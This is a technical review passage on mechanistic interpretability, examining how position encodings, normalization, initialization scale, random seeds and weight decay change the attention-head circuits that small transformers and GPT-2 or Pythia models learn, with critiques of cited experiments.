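In Google's Gemma 7B, which uses RoPE, previous-token heads work much as in the rotation example above. Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of each of the 128 pairs in the model's queries and keys, since a short pair can add little to the score at any angle. Low frequencies dominated in every layer. In the first layer, two of the 16 heads stood out for their use of the fastest frequencies. Both were positional, with one attending to the current token and the other to the previous one. They found consistent results in Llama 3.1 8B.

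Barbero and colleagues also proved that a RoPE head can attend to the previous token as sharply as one likes within a fixed length of text, while a head without position encoding cannot. Their counterexample uses repeated tokens, which a head without position encoding cannot distinguish. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 has similar trouble when two neighbouring tokens are identical, even though GPT-2 encodes position.

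The slow pairs barely rotate over short distances, so heads can use them to match content. Some heads use both fast and slow pairs. One head in Gemma attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text. Fast pairs help it locate the apostrophe, and a band of slow pairs appears to direct its attention to the marker when there is no apostrophe there.

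The name "RoPE" leaves out details that may matter to a circuit. Llama 3 raises the base $\theta$ from 10,000 to 500,000, which slows most of the rotations. Barbero and colleagues trained two-billion-parameter models without rotating the quarter of dimension pairs that would normally rotate slowest, and these models predicted text slightly better than ordinary RoPE models. Someone rebuilding a RoPE model needs to know the base and which pairs rotate.

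### Experiments that change only the encoding

*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) criticizes earlier work on induction heads for neglecting RoPE's contribution. There are still few controlled comparisons of circuits under different position encodings, but some appeared in 2025 and 2026.

RoPE may concentrate positional work in fewer heads. Gu and colleagues trained a six-layer model with each of six encodings, using five seeds, to classify the distance between two trigger words. RoPE learned fastest and generalized best. Ablating one first-layer head in the RoPE model cut accuracy by about 60%, while ablating any other head had almost no effect. They did not find this pattern with the other encodings and argue that the pattern follows from multiplying content by position. However, several of the other models failed the task, so they have no working circuit to compare. Absolute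 encoding, which came second, is a fairer comparison.

RoPE can also make induction circuits weaker. *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Roth and colleagues, 2026) compared two-layer models that used absolute encoding, RoPE, a mixture of the two, or ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. Each model was given a series of labelled examples and then an unlabelled item from one of the same classes. The models with absolute encoding had the strongest previous-token and induction heads. Those with RoPE or ALiBi had weaker heads and lower accuracy, and those with the mixture were in between.

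That is consistent with the proof that RoPE can produce sharp previous-token heads, because the proof doesn't cover how easily training finds them. With more varied data and short contexts, all four encodings could reach nearly perfect accuracy. Singh and colleagues' RoPE models also reached 99.99% on a similar task, using a different optimizer. The layout may have helped absolute encoding, because items and labels always alternated, so each position vector could mark a slot as holding either an item or a label.

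The largest comparison concerns a newer design that applies RoPE only in "local" layers, where each token can attend to a short window of recent text. The "global" layers, which can attend to all earlier text, have no position encoding. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) studied three 665-million-parameter models that another group had trained with the same hyperparameters. Each prompt listed which objects were in which boxes and asked which box held a particular object.

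They patched in activations from a second prompt, arranged so that the model's answer would show which method it used. A model using a positional method would choose the box at a particular place in the list, while one using a lexical method would look for the named object. They also trained a simple classifier to read an entry's place in the list from the residual stream. The results below are for the versions with a 16,000-token context.

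| Design | Positional answers | Lexical answers | List position read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, all layers global | 17.6% | 56.6% | 94.8% |
| RoPE, half the layers local | 19.4% | 46.6% | 91.6% |
| RoPE in local layers only | 10.0% | 68.6% | 82.7% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the global layers use RoPE. Removing it nearly halved the share of positional answers and made list position harder to read, while the classifier's accuracy at identifying the object stayed around 99%. With RoPE in every layer, the stream contained a good record of order even though RoPE adds no position vectors to it.

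The designs also failed on different tasks. When a prompt contained four keys that shared two of their four words, the model with RoPE throughout found the right value 84.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the model with RoPE only in local layers. The second model did much better when it had to return several values. Across 22 publicly available models, Enouen and Galhotra found a higher ratio of positional to content-based retrieval in every model with ordinary RoPE than in any model that varied the encoding between layers. Those models differ in many other ways, so the matched models are better evidence, though each design was apparently trained only once.

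None of these comparisons tests which induction route a model learns when both are available. To find out, a researcher could train small models under each of the three schemes, with several seeds, then patch the queries and keys of the models' induction heads separately. This need not take much compute, since Singh and colleagues' standard runs took about seven minutes each on a 2018 laptop.

### The starting size of learned position vectors

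Two models with learned position vectors can differ because those vectors were initialized differently. Ito, Cocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization*, trained transformers on a puzzle like a small Sudoku. The model received the four-by-four grid as a sequence of 16 tokens, so it had to learn which tokens shared a row or column. The researchers drew the initial position vectors from a normal distribution and varied its spread, $\sigma$, with 15 seeds for each value.

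All the models learned the training puzzles, but accuracy on new puzzles averaged 96% at $\sigma=0.2$, 89% at the default of 1, and 38% at 2. With small starting values, the learned vectors resembled the grid's true layout once they were rotated to line up their arbitrary axes. The closeness of this match correlated with accuracy on new puzzles (rank correlation 0.98). Accuracy dipped slightly at $\sigma=0.1$, however, which Ito and colleagues traced to the optimizer, Adam.

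A paper could therefore report "learned position embeddings" and still omit their starting size, which determines whether an analyst finds a clear map of the input. Someone who used the default size and checked only training accuracy would miss the difference. These were single-head models without a causal mask, so the learned vectors were their only source of information about order. A language model can also infer order from the mask, as GPT-2 does, and may depend less on the starting size of its position vectors.

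## How normalization changes training and analysis

Normalization keeps training stable, but it makes it harder to trace what a single component contributes to an answer. The two common formulas are LayerNorm and RMSNorm. For a stream vector $x$ with $d$ entries,

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{r}$$

$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2+\epsilon}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2+\epsilon}$$

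The gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every position in the text has its own $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $r$.

Designers also choose where to normalize. If $f$ is an attention layer or an MLP, the two usual placements are

$$\text{pre-norm: } x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad \text{post-norm: } \mathrm{LN}(x + f(x))$$

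The original 2017 transformer used post-norm. Pre-norm is now standard, with one more normalization before the unembedding. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a guide to writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, explains that gradients can explode under post-norm and make training unstable. The choice also affects analysis, because under pre-norm the residual stream remains a plain sum of everything the layers have added, while under post-norm each layer rescales the whole stream.

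### What folds into the weights

Suppose a pre-norm layer multiplies the normalized stream by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. Then

$$W\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) + b = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,C\big)\,x + (W\beta + b)$$

where $C$ is the matrix that subtracts the mean. Everything in the two brackets is constant once training ends, so an analyst can multiply it out once and use the result as the layer's new weights and bias. The model's outputs stay the same. Only the factor $1/\sigma$ is left over, and no fixed matrix can absorb it because it depends on the input.

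Scaling a vector to unit length makes each entry depend on the others. For example, scaling $(3, 4)$ divides it by 5, so the first entry becomes 0.6. If the 4 becomes an 8, the length rises to about 8.54 and the first entry falls to about 0.35, although the 3 did not change. RMSNorm has the same effect up to a constant factor. A head that reads only the first entry therefore gets a different number when another component writes to the second.

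Under post-norm, even the gain and bias are harder to fold into the next layer's weights, because the normalized vector also continues along the residual stream, where there is no matrix to absorb them.

### Why circuit papers left it out

Elhage and colleagues expanded the transformer into a sum of paths from input tokens to output logits, and studied each path by multiplying the matrices along it. This is exact only if every layer reads the stream linearly. Normalization divides by $\sigma$, which depends on the output of every other path, so the paths are no longer independent. They ignored normalization because it added complexity and because it merges into adjacent weights "up to a variable scaling".

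They also expected that batch normalization could replace it. Batch normalization uses averages over many examples. These are constant after training, so the operation can be folded entirely into the neighboring weights. But Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that batch normalization performs worse in language models because the data's statistics differ between training and use.

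The omission has left some confusion about the 2021 models. Elhage and colleagues mention "the layer normalization at the start of each layer" in a footnote and point to an appendix on how they handled it, which suggests that their models had it. But Baroni and colleagues cite the same paper as an example of training without normalization. Someone rebuilding the models from the later paper's description would wrongly leave normalization out.

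Many researchers now keep normalization in the model but "freeze" it during analysis, treating $1/\sigma$ as a constant. This makes the layer linear but ignores how a change in one component affects the scale of the others.

### Interference between subspaces

Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, argue that the leftover factor is too important to ignore. Many circuits seem to keep different kinds of information in separate subspaces of the stream. A previous-token head, for instance, needs a token's position and not its identity. Write the stream as $x = x_{\text{pos}} + x_{\text{type}}$ and let $P$ be the projection that picks out position. Without normalization, $Px = x_{\text{pos}}$. With pre-norm, leaving out the gain and constant factors, the head gets

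$$P\,\frac{x}{|x|} = \frac{x_{\text{pos}}}{|x_{\text{pos}} + x_{\text{type}}|}$$

so the token's identity affects the size of the position signal. The interference disappears only if the total length is the same for every combination of position and token. For that, Menary and colleagues show, each subspace must hold vectors of one fixed length, and the subspaces must be at right angles to each other. A model would have to learn this arrangement and might do so imperfectly.

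The interference stretches or shrinks queries, keys and values without changing their direction. Rescaling a query multiplies all its scores by the same factor, so it cannot change which token scores highest. Rescaling keys can, because each token's key has its own factor. Suppose two tokens score 105 and 100, which gives the first over 99% of the attention. If interference shrinks the first key by 3% and stretches the second by 3%, the scores become 101.85 and 103, and the first token's share drops to about 24%. Menary and colleagues call such a switch "circuit collapse". They predict that sharply focused heads will barely change under small disturbances, then change abruptly past a threshold.

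To test this, Menary and colleagues trained small transformers on addition problems and added random noise to the lengths of the queries and keys. At a noise level of 11%, 1% of the sharply focused attention patterns switched to another token. Two variants of the model reached 1% at noise levels of 7.5% and 5.5%. The 1% figure measures sensitivity to artificial noise, and nobody has measured how often circuits collapse on their own. Menary and colleagues say that they did not observe interference directly.

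They measured how much the lengths vary in the trained pre-norm model. Weighted by attention, 90% of the stream vectors were within 20% of the median length. This variation is large enough to include noise of the size they tested, but some of it may be unrelated to interference.

Another result from Menary and colleagues counts somewhat against the theory's practical importance. They compared pre-norm with a design that normalizes the queries, keys and values after the matrix multiplications, which removes the need for the special arrangement. The two were about equally accurate on familiar problems (91.4% for pre-norm and 91.0% for the alternative). On the hardest unfamiliar problems, pre-norm scored 66.7% and the alternative 46.8%, although the researchers had expected interference to do the most harm on unfamiliar inputs.

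### Normalization in modular addition

Neither Nanda and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues used normalization in their modular-addition networks. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, added LayerNorm to different parts of the same network. They otherwise followed Nanda and colleagues' setup closely, and trained on 30% of all sums for 10,000 epochs.

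| Inputs normalized | Seeds | When the network generalized |
|---|---|---|
| MLP only | 5 | First |
| MLP and attention | 5 | Second |
| Attention only | 5 | Third, slightly before the network with none |
| None | 5 | Last of these four |
| Attention values only | Not stated | Much earlier than with none, later than with MLP only |
| Attention queries and keys only | Not stated | Not within 10,000 epochs |

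They attribute the advantage of normalizing the MLP's input to the fact that it prevents the network, from the start of training, from using vector length as a shortcut. In the network without normalization, they repeatedly measured what the training loss would be if every MLP input had length one. While the network was memorizing its examples, this loss was far higher than the real one, so the network was relying on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. The gap shrank as the network began to generalize. Normalizing the values helps for a similar reason but less fully, because the MLP also receives the part of the stream that bypasses attention.

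The failure with queries and keys is harder to explain. Singh, Misra and Orvieto found that normalizing them made attention more concentrated, and argue that this hurts because the network has to combine information from both numbers. But the network with all its attention inputs normalized has the same restriction, and it generalized slightly sooner than the network with none normalized. Normalizing the values must therefore make up for the harm.

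The training cutoff also matters. Nanda and colleagues' original network took about 10,000 epochs to generalize, so a run that has not generalized by then may just be slow.

All four main variants ended up with Fourier-type solutions. Singh, Misra and Orvieto decomposed the embeddings into frequencies and compared the variance between frequencies with the variance within them. They treated a ratio above 1 as clear periodic structure. Every variant passed that threshold, in the same order in which the variants generalized. Networks with RMSNorm behaved very similarly, as did three-layer networks with a width of 64.

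The placement of normalization therefore changed the timing much more than the kind of solution. However, the ratio is a coarse measure because it cannot distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm, which both start from periodic embeddings. The networks may still differ in how they combine the two numbers.

The main danger for replication is stopping training too early. Someone who rebuilt one of the faster networks without its normalization might train for as long as the original took, see only memorization and report a failed replication. With more training, the same network could well have reached a Fourier-type solution.

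### Removing normalization from GPT-2

The factor that won't fold can also be removed. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced $\sigma$ in GPT-2 small with a constant averaged over a few prompts, so that the whole operation folds into the weights. Doing this everywhere at once broke the model beyond repair, so he froze one normalization at a time and trained the model briefly after each step. He started with the MLP inputs, then moved to the queries and keys, the values, and finally the normalization before the unembedding. The first token and the marker that separates documents temporarily needed their own constant because $\sigma$ is much larger there.

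Removing the normalization took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. On the Pile, a broad collection of text, the edited model's loss was 2.900, compared with 2.850 for a copy that had the same fine-tuning but kept its normalization. Heimersheim estimates that this increase in loss is like that from shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

In 2025 Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2 and added a penalty during fine-tuning that kept $\sigma$ similar across positions. They measured the loss on a version of the Pile that excluded sequences with tokens missing from the fine-tuning data.

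| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, normalization kept | Fine-tuned, normalization removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Some of the increase in loss comes from the fine-tuning itself, and for GPT-2 Large nearly all of it does. The largest model also has a serious flaw that the table doesn't show: its average loss on the unfiltered Pile was 130, because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences. Its median loss was close to the original model's.

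The edited models can be used to check a common shortcut. Direct logit attribution estimates a head's direct effect on the answer by multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix, with $\sigma$ frozen. Subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalizing again gives the true direct effect. In the earlier example, if a head wrote $(0, 4)$ and so turned $(3, 4)$ into $(3, 8)$, the shortcut would assign the head no effect on the first entry, but removing its output would raise that entry from 0.35 to 0.6. Heimersheim quotes colleagues who called this kind of problem one of many reasons interpretability researchers hate LayerNorm.

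Across the heads of the original GPT-2 small, the average error was 49% of the average true effect. It was 58% in the fine-tuned model with normalization and zero in the fine-tuned model without it. With $\sigma$ frozen, the contributions still add up to the model's actual logits, so the shortcut gives a valid breakdown of one run, but it is a poor way to predict the effect of removing a head. The 49% error therefore does not mean that half of the published attributions are wrong.

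Attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, was about as inaccurate in the edited model as in the others when tested on 480 IOI prompts. Researchers had partly blamed normalization for the method's errors, but other nonlinear parts of the transformer are probably responsible.

Removing normalization also disabled GPT-2 Medium's "confidence neurons", a few neurons in the last MLP that push all the logits up or down almost equally. An equal push leaves the probabilities unchanged, so these neurons can only matter by lengthening the residual stream, which makes the final normalization shrink everything else. Replacing the top three neurons' outputs with their averages raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the model without normalization. Ordinary fine-tuning had already weakened these neurons. The model without normalization was also more confident overall,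 though Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing these neurons only partly explains this.

The edit also changed how the model represents the first token. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's residual stream vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, far above that of other tokens. In the edited model, it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell less sharply, from 55% to 45%. A researcher who studied only the edited model would miss the confidence neurons and the first token's unusually long vector, even though the two models predict text almost equally well.

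On the IOI prompts, attribution patching gave very similar results for each layer in the original and edited versions of GPT-2 small. That suggests the task's information moves through the layers in much the same way in both, but it does not show that the same heads move it. All these models also learned their circuits with normalization in place, so removing it afterwards shows that GPT-2 can run without it but does not show which circuits would have formed in training without it.

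### Reading the layers of a chess network

Post-norm complicates the logit lens, a method for seeing what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. In a pre-norm model, the analyst takes the residual stream after that layer, applies the final normalization and multiplies by the unembedding. In a post-norm model, the stream would normally pass through two more normalizations in every remaining layer, so the output matrices were trained on vectors that had been through those steps.

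Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, ran into this problem with Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose 15-layer transformer treats each square as a token. To solve it, they set the outputs of all later attention layers and MLPs to zero but still ran the residual stream through the later normalizations, recalculating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ each time and keeping the gains but not the biases.

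This is necessary because of the gains. Without them, normalizing a vector that is already normalized would do nothing. Small differences between gains build up over repeated normalizations. If one entry has a gain of 0.5 and another a gain of 1 at each of ten normalizations, the first shrinks about a thousandfold relative to the second in only five layers.

The adapted lens gave sensible results, with playing strength rising with depth from a chess rating of 351 for moves read from the input, before any layer had run, to 2,268 for the full network. It also found thousands of "forgotten" puzzles, where the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Keeping the biases instead of dropping them changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer and left the set of forgotten puzzles nearly the same, so the finding doesn't depend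 on that choice.

No one knows whether post-norm itself contributes to the forgetting. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks, but no pre-norm version of Leela exists to compare them with.

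## How initialization, seeds and optimizers change circuits

Two models with the same heads, position encoding and normalization can still contain different circuits, because training starts from random weights. The five papers compared earlier omitted initialization and seeds more often than any other setting, so it matters how much these affect circuits.

### What a seed controls

A seed determines the particular values of the initial weights, the order of the data and, in a model with dropout, which activations are switched off at each training step. The initialization scale is a separate setting that determines how large the initial weights tend to be.

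Changing the seed can change which head in a layer takes on a given role. A layer adds up its heads' outputs, so swapping all the matrices of head 3 with those of head 7 leaves the layer's output unchanged. The starting weights of every head in a layer also come from the same distribution, so head 3 is no more likely than head 7 to become a previous-token head. If exactly one of a layer's 12 heads takes that role in each of two copies trained with different seeds, the chance that it has the same number in both is 1 in 12.

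Layers can't be reordered the way heads within a layer can, because layer 5 uses layer 4's output. A researcher can therefore look for a previous-token head in layer 4 of a retrained copy, but the head number in a label like "head 11 of layer 4" is meaningful only for the original weights.

### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott describes five senses in which two circuits can match, including function, position and timing. He treats a shared function as the minimum and the others as additional evidence. For example, a head with the same function in two models might appear at different points in training, and that difference may need explaining.

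He tested timing and position on previous-token heads, using nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. He ran the models on ten English stories and scored each head by the average share of its attention that went to the previous token. He then tracked the highest-scoring head in each model across 16 checkpoints.

In all 36 models the score rose at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and a single smooth curve explained 95% of the variation across models and checkpoints. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose faster and peaked higher. The location of the strongest heads varied more than the timing. In Pythia-14M they formed in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others, and across model sizes they tended only loosely towards the middle layers.

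The timing result is less precise than it looks because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000. Heads that formed at steps 550 and 950 would seem to have formed together. Trott also identified the heads by their attention patterns and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions, so "function" here means an attention pattern that usually accompanies the function.

### Comparing every head in 1,210 models

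Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared all the heads in a model, whatever their roles. They trained GPT-style models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these varied the number of layers (2, 4 or 8), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), the presence of MLPs, and the optimizer (Adam or AdamW), with 50 retrained copies of each. The other two were versions of GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads), with five copies of each.

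To score a head, they picked one copy as the anchor, $m$, and looked in every other copy, $n$, for the head in the same layer with the most similar attention pattern. The stability of anchor head $i$ is the average of these best matches:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\ \max_j\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A^m_i(p),\,A^n_j(p)\big)$$

$N$ is the number of copies, $P$ is a set of 100 prompts, and $A^m_i(p)$ is all of the head's attention weights on prompt $p$, written as one vector. Because $j$ runs over all the heads in the layer, their arbitrary numbering does not matter.

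In a model with 8 layers, 8 heads and MLPs, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose towards the output. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers, and in the 8- and 12-layer models the low point came around the middle. Letting a head match any layer of the other copy raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still had their best match in the same layer, but heads in middle layers often matched a head in a neighbouring layer, much like the previous-token heads that formed in layer 3 or layer 4.

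Bali and colleagues also zeroed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model performed. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more, although the correlations within each layer were small and noisy. If this pattern holds, the heads most worth explaining would be the hardest to find again in a replication.

### What the stability score can and cannot show

A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated heads would score, and the paper's text doesn't give that baseline. Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine cannot fall below zero, and very different heads can score well above zero. Take one head that attends only to the previous token and another that spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones. Their patterns have a cosine of 0.68 on a 5-token prompt, 0.42 on 20 tokens, and 0.30 on 50 tokens.

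Bali and colleagues report that stability drops sharply as prompts grow from 5 to 50 tokens, and they attribute the drop to more varied interactions between tokens. Some of it would happen anyway, because the score for unrelated heads falls as prompts get longer.

High similarity scores can also mislead. Suppose that at some position two heads both put 80% of their attention on the first token, and each put the remaining 20% on a different token. The cosine similarity of their attention patterns at that position is 0.94, even though what the heads do may depend mainly on the 20%.

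Taking the best match also favours models with more heads, because they have more candidates. If unrelated heads scored anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 with equal probability, the best of 8 would average about 0.66 and the best of 16 about 0.68. This bias is small, but it could explain the reported difference, since the gap between the most and least stable layers was only "modestly larger" with 8 heads than with 16. The 16-head models also had twice as many attention parameters, because the configuration files keep every head at size 64.

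Several anchor heads can match the same head in another copy, so a layer with three previous-token heads would look perfectly stable even if every other copy had only one. Bali and colleagues found that heads differ more from one another in the middle layers than in early or late layers. In a layer of similar heads, almost any candidate is a good match, so part of the dip in stability in the middle layers may reflect how varied the heads are rather than how much they change between seeds. Matching heads one to one and subtracting the score of randomly paired heads would help separate these effects.

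Another weakness is that every comparison for a configuration uses the same anchor copy, so an unusual anchor would lower all of that configuration's scores. Each GPT-2 small result is based on four such comparisons.

The claim that the residual stream is more stable than the heads relies on comparing two different measures. For the stream, Bali and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the same pairs of inputs have similar representations in both models. CKA ignores rotations and describes a whole layer at once, while the head score compares individual attention patterns. A CKA of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.7 are on different scales, so comparing them can't show whether the stream or the heads are more stable. Measuring the heads' outputs with CKA as well would make the comparison fairer.

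### Weight decay

The comparison of optimizers avoids some of these problems, because the two sets of models have the same number of heads and were tested on the same prompts. AdamW clearly raised head stability in all the attention-only models and in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs, but only slightly in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, was nearly the same with either optimizer. Two training setups can therefore produce models that predict text about equally well but differ in how well their heads match between copies.

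The experiment mostly compares some weight decay with none, so the label "AdamW" is slightly misleading. AdamW differs from Adam in how it applies weight decay, but the configuration files show that the Adam models had no weight decay, while the AdamW models had a weight decay of 0.1. For GPT-2 small, the learning rate also differed (0.00005 with Adam and 0.0001 with AdamW), so that pair cannot isolate the effect of either setting.

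Bali and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps by stopping the weights from growing. As evidence, they found that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all ten of the 8- and 12-layer configurations, but it ranged from −0.03 to −0.84, and each value was calculated from only 8 or 12 layers.

Weight decay may instead have raised similarity by flattening the attention patterns. Smaller queries and keys give smaller attention scores, which spread attention more evenly, and flatter patterns resemble each other more, whichever heads they come from. The missing baseline would also show whether weight decay raised the similarity of randomly paired heads as much as that of the best matches. If it did, attention would be more evenly spread but the heads would be no more reproducible.

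### Same task, different circuit

Attention patterns are indirect evidence about circuits, but Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, worked out the full circuits of three small models trained with one recipe. The input contained pairs that formed a chain, such as "A B", "B C" and "C D", mixed with pairs from three other chains. Starting from A, the model had to retrieve B, C and D. Each model had 12 layers with one head each, so head numbering could not cause confusion.

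All three models solved the task. In each, the first useful head linked the two tokens of every pair, much as a previous-token head does. Muşat describes the circuits as otherwise "very different". Each used four heads, although three would have been enough. He checked the circuits by replacing every head's attention with an idealized version of its supposed role, and the error stayed low.

The order of learning was far more regular than the wiring. In 64 other models with between 1 and 8 layers, the error on B always fell first, then the error on C, and so on along the chain. The task partly forces this order, since a model that can't find B has no way to look up C. The task didn't constrain the wiring in this way, and the same training recipe produced three different circuits. Muşat does not list the seeds, but random variation is the obvious explanation.

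*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's initial weights determine which layers its induction circuit forms in. An induction circuit spans two layers, so a model with three layers of one head each has three possible places for it: layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Several such circuits can begin to form at once and compete, and sharp boundaries separate the regions of starting values that favour each one. Near a boundary, a tiny change in the starting weights would be enough to move the circuit to other layers. This result is for simplified attention-only models, in which a handful of coordinates can describe the whole course of training.

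A component's role can also change during a single training run. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed four tasks, including IOI and greater-than, through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model also had successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence ("Friday" after "Thursday"). Late in training, a head in layer 5 stopped being the main successor head just as a head in layer 11 took on more of that role. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady.

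They measured how much each of the IOI algorithm's three steps contributed at successive checkpoints, to see whether the algorithm changed along with the heads. First, induction and duplicate-token heads pass information to the S-inhibition heads. Second, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers. Third, the name movers write the answer, alongside heads that suppress the wrong name. The contributions did not shift dramatically and generally stayed above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. Similar circuits appeared in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the smallest had no duplicate-token heads. The timing also matched across sizes, with name movers appearing between about 2 and 8 billion training tokens.

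The main analysis follows one run at each model size, so this evidence covers training time and size but not seeds. Tigges and colleagues also chose the heads at each checkpoint by testing for the known roles, so they could have missed a new kind of component that had taken over part of the task. Still, if a head can stop acting as a name mover within one run, a list of exact heads describes a checkpoint more than the model as a whole.

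### Are retrained copies just rotated?

Some differences between copies are only harmless rotations of the residual stream, because random starting weights give each copy its own orientation. McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that these rotations account for most of the difference between copies.

He trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy of Pythia-70M and applied it to the activations of eight others. In most layers it did worse than simply guessing the average activation every time. He then fitted a rotation for each pair of copies:

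$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I}\ \|A_n O - A_1\|_F$$

$A_1$ and $A_n$ hold the two copies' activations on the same text, with their averages subtracted, and $O$ can be any matrix that preserves lengths and angles. With this correction alone, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Tiny two-layer models trained to match brackets gave similar results.

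One of McCann's own controls weakens the evidence from this recovery. On the bracket models, he fed the autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance. It explained 97% to 99% for real activations from another copy, after rotation. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the rotation aligned the overall shape of the two activation distributions, but it is much weaker evidence that the individual features match.

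A better test is whether the same feature responds to the same tokens in both copies. For Pythia-70M, the average correlation in feature strength was under 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Rotation improves the match, but most of the variation in a typical feature's strength remains unexplained. McCann accepts that rotation doesn't account for all of the difference between the copies.

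Another of his results is hard to reconcile with the main claim. When he trained a separate autoencoder on each copy, the average cosine between a feature's direction and its closest match in the other copy was 0.91 to 0.93 in most layers, without any rotation. A random rotation in 512 dimensions should destroy such matches, because the closest of about 4,000 unrelated directions would have a cosine of only about 0.2. Autoencoders trained with different seeds also differ, even on the same model. One possibility is that all the autoencoders started from the same random directions and moved little during training, in which case the high cosine would not be evidence about the models.

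In the bracket models, McCann searched for the reordering and rotation that brought two copies' weights closest together, but the weights remained far apart. The effects of ablating ten components in one copy correlated with the effects in another at only 0.52 to 0.69, although the copies shared their input and output matrices, which should have made them more alike than ordinary retrained copies. Comparisons of features between copies should still correct for rotation first, but the correction does not turn one copy's circuit into the other's. McCann did not test any model larger than 70 million parameters.

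### The scale of the starting weights

Retrained copies differ in their random draws but share an initialization scale, and changing that scale can change the algorithm a model learns. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed this with prompts that contain a number followed by two operation tokens. Token 1 adds 5, token 2 adds 1, token 3 subtracts 2 and token 4 subtracts 8. Of the 16 possible pairs, 14 followed this arithmetic during training. The training data deliberately treated (3, 4) as subtracting 6 instead of 10, and left out (4, 3).

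The model's answer for the missing pair, (4, 3), shows what it has learned. It will subtract 10 if it applies the two operations one after the other, but only 6 if it memorizes pairs and ignores their order, because it will then treat (4, 3) like (3, 4).

They drew each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation

$$\sigma = d_{\text{in}}^{-\gamma}$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to the layer. Many default schemes correspond to $\gamma=0.5$, according to *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025). With 256 inputs, that gives a standard deviation of 0.063, while $\gamma=0.8$ gives 0.012.

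Models with small starting weights subtracted 10, while those with larger starting weights subtracted 6. With very large weights, deep models failed even on the pairs they had trained on. In a two-layer model that memorized pairs, the first attention layer merged the two operation tokens at the end of the prompt, and the second layer brought in the number. Models with small starting weights instead learned a separate mapping for each operation and combined them. Zhang and colleagues explain that a network with tiny starting weights has to build up its capacity gradually, and learning four operations requires less capacity than memorizing a table of pairs.

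The pattern also held in GPT-2 over four runs. Raising the learning rate or weight decay, within limits, also pushed models towards the step-by-step solution. For the main results, Zhang and colleagues trained each model with nine learning rates and kept the best accuracy for each solution, averaged over three seeds. Their map therefore shows which solution a given scale can reach, not how often an ordinary run would reach it.

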